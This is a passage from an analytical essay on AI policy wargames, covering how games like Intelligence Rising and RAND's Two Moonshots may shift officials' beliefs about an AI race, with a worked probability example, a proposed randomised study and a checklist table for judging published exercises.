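Suppose an official puts that chance at 70 per cent before playing, and so favours care. After the game, the official thinks racing is even more dangerous, which raises c to 30 and lowers the required chance to 53 per cent (16 ÷ 30). But the official has also watched the other team cheat, and now thinks the rival is only 50 per cent likely to be careful. Because this is below 53 per cent, the official should switch to racing, despite being more worried about it.

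The existing evidence shows only that these exercises can change people's beliefs. Players in RAND's 1995 exercise came to see attacks on computer networks as a more serious threat, and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising became more afraid of an AI race while running the game. Nobody seems to have measured whether an AI game makes players more likely to recommend racing.

Intelligence Rising also reached fewer officials than the debate might suggest, at least in the 43 games. Existing groups arranged 38 of them, of which half were for students, university courses or other training courses, and four were for AI companies. No category was specifically for governments, although officials may have taken part in games in other categories. Any players who learned from these games to expect a race were mostly people who may work on AI policy later.

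To test this, organisers could randomly assign officials to a race game, a game about inspecting data centres under a treaty, or two hours of reading about AI competition. They should ask separate questions about how likely the rival is to race, how dangerous a race would be, and what the official would recommend, because a single question about "concern" would hide the problem in the example above. Asking again six months later would show whether the effect had lasted.

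### Questions for a published exercise

A reader can judge most published exercises with a few questions. The table applies them to Two Moonshots, in which a Chinese crash programme and then an American company's claim force a decision:

| Question | Two Moonshots |
|---|---|
| Could this kind of game support the conclusions? | Mostly. Predd and colleagues describe what players debated and wanted, and don't declare either racing or an entente to be the right choice. |
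| Did different people design the game and interpret it? | No. Researchers from the same RAND initiative did both. |
| Which findings did the scenario make likely? | The players' wish for better ways to check technical claims, because both turns depend on such a claim. |
| Can readers see what each group decided? | Not from the published summary, which describes types of player and gives no counts. |
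| Could a rival respond? | No. China's moves were part of the script. |
| Did anyone check for effects afterwards? | The summary reports no follow-up with the players or the government. |

The fourth question deserves the most attention because the most interesting claims about Two Moonshots link players' beliefs to their advice. For example, the link between expecting a first-mover advantage and wanting an aggressive response could be a clear pattern in all six groups or reflect a few outspoken people in two of them. If the notes are detailed enough, RAND could clear this up without another run by publishing a table with one anonymous row per group, showing the group's recommendation in each turn and how many of its members expected a lasting advantage.
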